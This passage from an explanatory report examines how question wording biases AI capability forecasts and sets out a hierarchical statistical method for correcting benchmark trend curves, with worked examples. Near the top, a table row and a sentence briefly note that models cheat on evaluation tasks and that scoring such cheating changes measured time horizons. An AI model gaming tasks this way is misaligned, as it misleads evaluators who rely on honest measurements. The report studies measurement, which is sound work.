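| Times from a project's own programmers instead of contractors | 5–18 times | 2.3–4.2 | 16–28 | 7–12 |
| Scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | over 23 times | over 4.5 | over 31 | over 13 |

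The third row comes from only a few problems in METR's own software. The programmers who worked on that software were much faster than outside contractors because they already knew the code. If the first three choices affect every model equally, they shift the curve up or down without changing the doubling time. The treatment of cheating would also change the doubling time if newer models cheat more often. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement.

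The human completion times assigned to tasks can also change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. Annotators estimated the SWE-bench times, and four bugs they expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating times for the easiest tasks shortens the horizons of the weakest models most, which makes the trend steeper.

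For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely, the largest documented difference comes from the harness software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. A trend that used the standard harness for older models and the OpenAI-specific one for GPT-6 Astra would include a 37-point step from the change of harness. That step is far larger than most paraphrase effects, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

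### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project compared forecasts from a survey of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. The table adds the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, assume the best available set-ups. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches human experts.

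| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench and OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so the close match there depends on a change in the measurement. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench was far too low. They had warned that it might be, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models the forecast was based on.

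These results cannot show whether wording distorted the forecasts, because forecasts and outcomes were scores on the same benchmark. A constant wording gap is present in both and cancels out. A gap that grows steadily also goes undetected, because the forecaster extrapolates it along with the real progress and the published score includes both. The FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, and it would have been equally accurate if part of the rise had come from models becoming better suited to the published format.

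The survey's errors are no more informative about wording. Its forecasts were 0.55 logits too high on SWE-bench Verified, 0.57 too low on OSWorld and 1.03 too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some Cybench forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected laboratories to avoid reporting strong hacking results. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts for calibration. With errors this large on so few benchmarks, a wording effect of 0.2 logits would be hard to detect even if someone had also measured the outcomes on reworded questions.

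## How to correct a capability curve for wording

Past forecasts can't reveal the effect of wording, so a forecaster who wants to remove it has to measure the wording gap on models of different ages, subtract it from the published scores and fit the trend again. Researchers have tested the measuring steps many times, but the correction itself is an inference from their results and from ordinary statistics. No published forecast appears to have used the whole procedure.

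| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what kind of performance the curve should describe | Established |
| 2. Choose a fixed set of equivalent wordings and have people check them | Established |
| 3. Run all the wordings on old and new models, with repeated runs and one sound grader | Each part established, but few studies combine them |
| 4. Calculate each model's wording gap in logits | Simple arithmetic on measured scores |
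| 5. Fit a line to the gaps against release date | Inferred |
| 6. Subtract the gap and refit the capability trend | Inferred, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made a similar adjustment for task familiarity |
| 7. Carry the gap's uncertainty into the threshold date | Standard statistics, untested for wording |

### Choosing the target

Average performance over ordinary wordings is the natural target for a forecast about everyday use. That average depends on the mix of wordings, so the forecaster has to define "ordinary". Thakur and colleagues' program ranks four families of rewording by how well they suit a problem, then allots variations to them in the proportions 1.0, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40. This is a reasonable way to look for failures, but an average over the results would reflect those settings and not how people write. Weighting each kind of wording by its frequency in real user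 requests would give a better estimate of performance in everyday use.

A forecast of dangerous capabilities may need to estimate the best performance a determined user could get. In that case, the forecaster should pick the best wording using half of the questions and score it on the other half, so that a lucky wording doesn't inflate the result. Best-case accuracy is too generous for this purpose, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording produced the right one. Faghih and colleagues use it instead as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows.

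Measuring reliability under every wording requires worst-case accuracy on a fixed list of wordings. Worst-case accuracy needs its own curve because the wording gap doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right under every wording on the list.

The forecaster must also decide how far the result should generalise. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical methods from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy covers all questions of that kind. NIST tested 22 leading models and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain.

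The choice of ten wordings adds no error if those ten are the only ones that matter, but if they stand for all the ordinary ways of asking, they are a sample, and a different ten would have given a different gap. An interval calculated for the wrong case will be too wide or too narrow. When Messing applied intervals meant for a wider population to a fixed panel of prompts and judges, they contained the true value 99–100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

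### Collecting the data

Messing's conditions for treating prompts as interchangeable are a good starting point for choosing wordings. Every wording must keep the same task, question content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. People should then check that the meaning hasn't changed, because the error rate depends on how the paraphrases were produced. Mizrahi and colleagues used a language model to generate instructions in three ways, and on one benchmark the share that human checkers accepted ranged from 79% to 96%.

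The list of wordings should stay fixed for as long as the trend runs. Keeping the list private is also safer, because developers might otherwise train newer models on the paraphrases, which would shrink the gap for a reason unrelated to ability.

The models used to measure the gap, called anchor models, should include some of the oldest and some of the newest on the curve. Each anchor model should answer the questions in the published wording and in all the alternatives using the same set-up, because comparing new results on the alternatives with an old leaderboard score would mix the effect of wording with changes in software, settings and grading. One grader, with a fixed version and prompt, should mark all the answers. Two runs of each prompt on a subset of questions are enough to estimate chance variation.

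Each anchor's wording gap is then its logit on the published wording minus its average logit on the alternatives. Anchors that score close to 0% or 100% have logits too imprecise to be of much use. On a four-option test, the forecaster can replace the logit with ln[(p − 0.25)/(1 − p)] to allow for guessing.

### The hierarchical model

A forecaster can estimate the gaps first and the trend afterwards, or estimate everything together with a hierarchical model. Such a model gives each question, wording and AI model its own effect and assumes that effects of the same type come from a common distribution. An estimate based on little data is then pulled towards the average for its type, which statisticians call partial pooling. For wording, the model could be

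logit of the chance of a correct answer = α + β·t(m) + u(m) + b(j) + w(k) + d(m, k) + P(k)·[g₀ + g₁·t(m)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α + β·t(m) | Trend in average-wording performance, where t(m) is the release date |
| u(m) | How far model m is above or below the trend |
| b(j) | How easy item j is |
| w(k) | Effect of wording k on all models |
| d(m, k) | Model-by-wording interaction |
| P(k)·[g₀ + g₁·t(m)] | Wording gap, where P(k) is 1 for the published wording and 0 for the others |

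The terms u, b, w and d are random effects with mean zero. The forecaster wants to know the bias of the published wording, so that wording gets the gap line instead of a random w(k). The slope of the published trend is β + g₁ and the corrected slope is β. Models with only a published score can stay in the fit, because the gap line estimates their correction.

The equation combines parts that other researchers have used separately. Messing treats questions and prompts as random effects and includes the model-by-prompt interaction. He gives each AI model a fixed effect because evaluators choose models deliberately. A trend instead needs a date term and random scatter around it. He also includes a question-by-prompt interaction, which would be worth adding here. Without it, answers to the same reworded question look more independent than they are, and the intervals are too narrow.

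The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting this type of model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *HiBayES* and list prompts among the sources of variation it can include. They designed it partly for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average is about 78% because most of the questions were reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate is halfway between the two domains. A similar imbalance arises when evaluators run one wording more often than the rest.

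The method is Bayesian, so the user must state in advance which values are plausible, in the form of a prior. With ten wordings and a few AI models, the choice of prior can affect the answer. The *HiBayES* example uses a prior for the spread between domains that gives only a 13% chance to values above 0.15 logits. A forecaster who used the same prior for the model-by-wording interaction would underestimate a true spread of 0.15 and get an interval that was too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the data.

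Leaving out the interaction has a similar effect. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits random effects for brand, language, provider and prompt to the scores a classifier gave to AI answers. It also warns that the leftover variance contains interactions, so analysts shouldn't describe it as pure noise between repeats. In a capability trend, extra runs would reduce the noise in that variance but not the interactions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives simple code for a model with separate random effects for sessions and questions. It advises also letting effects differ between sessions or questions where the design calls for it, unless the model then fails to converge.

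A fixed effect is a better choice when the question is about particular formats. Rosenthal and colleagues gave each formatting choice in their image tests its own fixed effect and found that capital-letter option labels raised accuracy by about 6 points compared with lowercase ones. Random effects suit a forecaster who regards the tested wordings as examples from a much larger set.

Near-copies are a further difficulty, because ten similar paraphrases contain less information than ten varied ones. If the interaction effects of any two wordings have a correlation of r, then K wordings are worth

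K / [1 + (K − 1)·r]

independent ones. Ten wordings with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.7. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that groups prompts with similar meanings and pools the results within each group. On tests of resistance to adversarial attacks, it reduced average errors by 4% to 73%. The grouping would need a change before it could work here, since all valid paraphrases of a question have the same meaning. A forecaster could group them by style or by the method that produced them.

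The equation gives the chance of success on one question, while a benchmark score averages over easy and hard questions. A model with a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty is at 2.2 logits on that question, but if question difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, it needs about 3.4 to score 90% overall. The forecaster should therefore use the fitted model to predict the whole benchmark score at each date and find where that score reaches 90%. For the same reason, the forecaster can't put a gap calculated from overall scores directly into the equation.

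NIST found that when their assumptions are sound, hierarchical models give accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The simpler two-stage calculation is therefore a useful check. If the two estimates differ by much, the hierarchical model's assumptions are the first thing to examine.

### A corrected curve

Suppose evaluators can still run all four models on the invented curve. They test each with the published wording and ten checked alternatives, and the gap grows steadily from 0.10 logits at year 0 to 0.30 at year 3.

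| Year | Published score | Published logit | Wording gap | Corrected logit | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 68.2% |
| 3 | 82% | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 77.1% |

The gap rises by 0.067 logits a year, so the slope falls from 0.505 to 0.439. The corrected line reaches 90% at year 5.25 instead of 4.36, a delay of nearly 11 months. No score changed by more than 5 points.

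The ten wordings are a sample, and their effects differ between models. If this interaction between wording and model has a standard deviation of 0.15 logits, the average over ten wordings has a standard error of 0.15/√10, or 0.047 logits, for each model. Dividing this by √5, as for the random scatter earlier, gives a standard error of 0.021 logits a year for the slope of the gap. A range of two standard errors either side puts the corrected slope between 0.396 and 0.481 logits a year. With the average gap held fixed at 0.20 logits, the 90% date is then between years 4.9 and 5.7.

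That range covers only one source of error and leaves out uncertainty in the average gap. If the wordings also differ by 0.15 logits in their effect on all models, two standard errors on the average gap move the date by about three months either way. The range also leaves out the scatter of the models around the trend, the choice of questions, variation between runs, and the possibility that progress stops following a straight line. To include these, the forecaster can draw many sets of values from the fitted hierarchical model, calculate a threshold date for each, and report the middle 95% of the dates. A simpler alternative is to resample questions, wordings and models from the original data, keeping all versions of a question together.

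The range would be wider if the ten wordings were similar to one another. If they were equivalent to only 2.7 independent wordings, the same calculation would give a range from year 4.7 to year 6.1.

### What more data would reduce

The table shows how the design affects the standard error of the gap's slope in the invented example, again counting only the interaction.

| Design | Standard error (logits a year) |
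|---|---|
| Ten wordings, all four models | 0.021 |
| Ten wordings, oldest and newest models only | 0.022 |
| Forty wordings, all four models | 0.011 |
| Ten wordings, seven yearly models | 0.009 |

Testing only the oldest and newest models is almost as precise as testing all four, so it works as a small pilot study. However, two models can't show whether the gap changed steadily, because a straight line fits any two points.

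Testing more wordings reduces the error in each model's gap and in the average gap. Testing more models reduces the error in the slope, especially if the added models extend the period covered. But it doesn't correct a fault in the wordings that affects every model, such as a paraphrase that leaves out a number.

Testing more questions reduces the error from sampling them. Differences in the questions' overall difficulty largely cancel in the gap, but a wording can still help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose the difference between a model's mark on the published wording and its average mark on the alternatives has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. With 500 questions, the gap then has a standard error of 1.3 points, or 0.05 logits at a score of 50%, which is about the same as the error from ten wordings. Adding questions would therefore help until the interaction became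 the main source of error. If the target is performance on exactly the questions tested, their selection adds no error.

Repeating the same prompt reduces only the random variation between its runs. When testing many wordings in full is impractical, PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, can estimate the scores from a small share of the answers.

### Models that evaluators can't run again

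Developers withdraw old commercial models, and a forecaster can't tell from a withdrawn model's stored replies to the published wording how it would have answered a different wording. The forecaster must instead estimate its gap from similar models, which adds uncertainty. In the invented example, testing a model with ten wordings leaves an error of 0.047 logits from the interaction. Estimating its gap from a line fitted to other models leaves an error of 0.15 logits, because nobody has measured how well the published wording suited that model.

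Results from Faghih and colleagues show how hard it is to choose such a line. They tested three generations of OpenAI models on the same checked paraphrases. The table gives the gaps, calculated from their published accuracies. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
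| SimpleQA | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The averages include the original question, so the true gaps are slightly larger. From the oldest model to the newest, the gap shrank on SimpleQA and grew on the other three benchmarks, so a rate measured on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. The MATH-500 results are imprecise because they come from only 152 questions.

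The large logit gaps all occur in models that scored about 94% on the original wording, where a few faulty paraphrases can create a large false gap. On GSM8K, all 13 models in the study lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, whether they scored 63% or 95%. Among the six Qwen3 models, the smallest and largest lost similar numbers of points (4.4 and 5.4), but the loss in logits was 0.18 for the smallest and 0.71 for the largest. The small share of question pairs that people judged not equivalent could account for a loss of this size, so the growing logit gap on GSM8K may be partly or even mostly an artefact.

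In Romanou and colleagues' data, by contrast, the paraphrase gap was close to zero for every model except GPT-5. A forecaster has reason to allow for the gap growing, staying the same or shrinking, and should report the threshold date for each case.

Suppose only the models from years 2 and 3 of the invented curve are still available, with measured gaps of 0.23 and 0.30. The average gap is 0.27, but the difference between the two gaps is no larger than its standard error, so these two models aren't enough to establish a trend in the gap. The table shows three lines that pass through the average.

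| Assumption | Gap at year 0 | Gap at year 3 | Corrected slope | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing gap | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.439 | 5.25 |
| Constant gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.505 | 4.89 |
| Shrinking gap | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.572 | 4.61 |

All three dates are later than the uncorrected 4.36, so the direction of the correction is clearer than its size. If a growing gap stayed at 0.30 after year 3 and the published scores continued along their line, the date would be 4.96 instead of 5.25. The dates are bounds only if the true change in the gap is within the range the forecaster chose, and the interaction adds uncertainty to each date.

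Forecasters can avoid the problem in future by testing each new model with the fixed wordings when it comes out.

### Errors that spoil a correction

Each model's score needs its own correction. In the corrected example, the scores fell by 2.5, 4.0, 4.8 and 4.9 percentage points, or about 4 on average. Subtracting 4 points from every score would delay the 90% date by 7 months instead of 11, because a flat deduction is too large for the oldest model and too small for the newest.

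Mixing worst-case and ordinary scores on one curve causes much larger errors. Phi-4's worst-case accuracy on GSM8K was 3.1 logits below its reported score. Adding the worst-case figure to a curve of ordinary scores would create a false drop equal to six years of progress on the hypothetical curve.

Corrections for contamination and wording can overlap. Suppose a model scores 82% on a benchmark and 80% once evaluators remove the questions it saw in training. Rewording the full benchmark lowers its score by 5 points, partly because the model had memorised some of the original text. Subtracting both drops from 82% gives 75%, but this counts some of the lost points twice. The forecaster should remove the leaked questions first, then measure the wording gap on the rest.

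The same applies to task familiarity. A forecaster who gives every model equal practice before testing must measure the gap after that practice. This is especially important with Wang and Heckel's method, which rewards a model for giving its most common answer and so probably makes its answers more consistent across wordings.

Some rewordings keep the right answer but make the question harder. If one of ten alternatives lowers every model's score by one logit, it adds 0.1 logits to the average gap and delays the corrected date by almost three months. Rewordings such as Thakur and colleagues' "added ambiguity" are useful for testing robustness but not for estimating ordinary performance. Human checkers should judge a sample of rewordings without knowing how the models answered. If they check only the rewordings that models failed, they will remove some valid but difficult ones and underestimate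 the gap.

### When to leave the curve alone

A forecaster should leave the curve uncorrected when predicting the published score itself, or when the gap is constant and only the slope matters. The average over paraphrases may also be the wrong standard. Benchmark writers may have worded the original questions carefully, and a positive gap could mean that the paraphrases are worse questions. The published wording might then be a better test of the underlying ability, though still a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary requests.

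A correction can also be unimportant when the forecast is already very uncertain. Ho and colleagues extended their capability index to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Suppose every benchmark in the index had a slope of 2 and a wording gap that grew as fast as the one in the invented example. Correcting for three years of that growth would lower the capability forecast by 0.1 units. In their conversion, the horizon is proportional to exp(3.69 × capability), so it would fall to about 12 weeks, well inside the original interval.

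Correcting the slope removes an error equal to g₁, the true slope of the gap, but adds the error in estimating g₁. It therefore improves the slope on average only if g₁ is larger in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. On average, the square of the measured gap slope exceeds g₁² by the squared standard error, so the measured gap slope should be at least √2, or about 1.4, standard errors from zero. In the invented example, it is 3.1 standard errors from zero.

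For the threshold date, a practical test is to choose in advance the smallest change that would affect a decision, such as six months. The forecaster then calculates the change in the date and its 95% interval:

- If the whole interval is beyond six months, correct the curve.
- If the whole interval is within six months either way, leave the curve uncorrected and report the interval as an allowance for wording.
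- If the interval crosses the six-month line, publish both curves or test more wordings and models.

In the corrected example, the delay is between about 7 and 16 months when the average gap is held fixed, so the forecaster should correct the curve. If the gaps had grown only from 0.05 to 0.06, the best estimate of the delay would be 1.5 months, with an interval from about one month earlier to five months later, and the published curve would be good enough.

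Luettgau and colleagues propose another test, which treats two results as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies completely inside the wider one. That rule is risky here because a gap measured on very few questions has a wide interval, which could easily contain the interval for another model's gap even if the two gaps were quite different. The six-month test avoids this problem because a wide interval would cross the line and make the result inconclusive.
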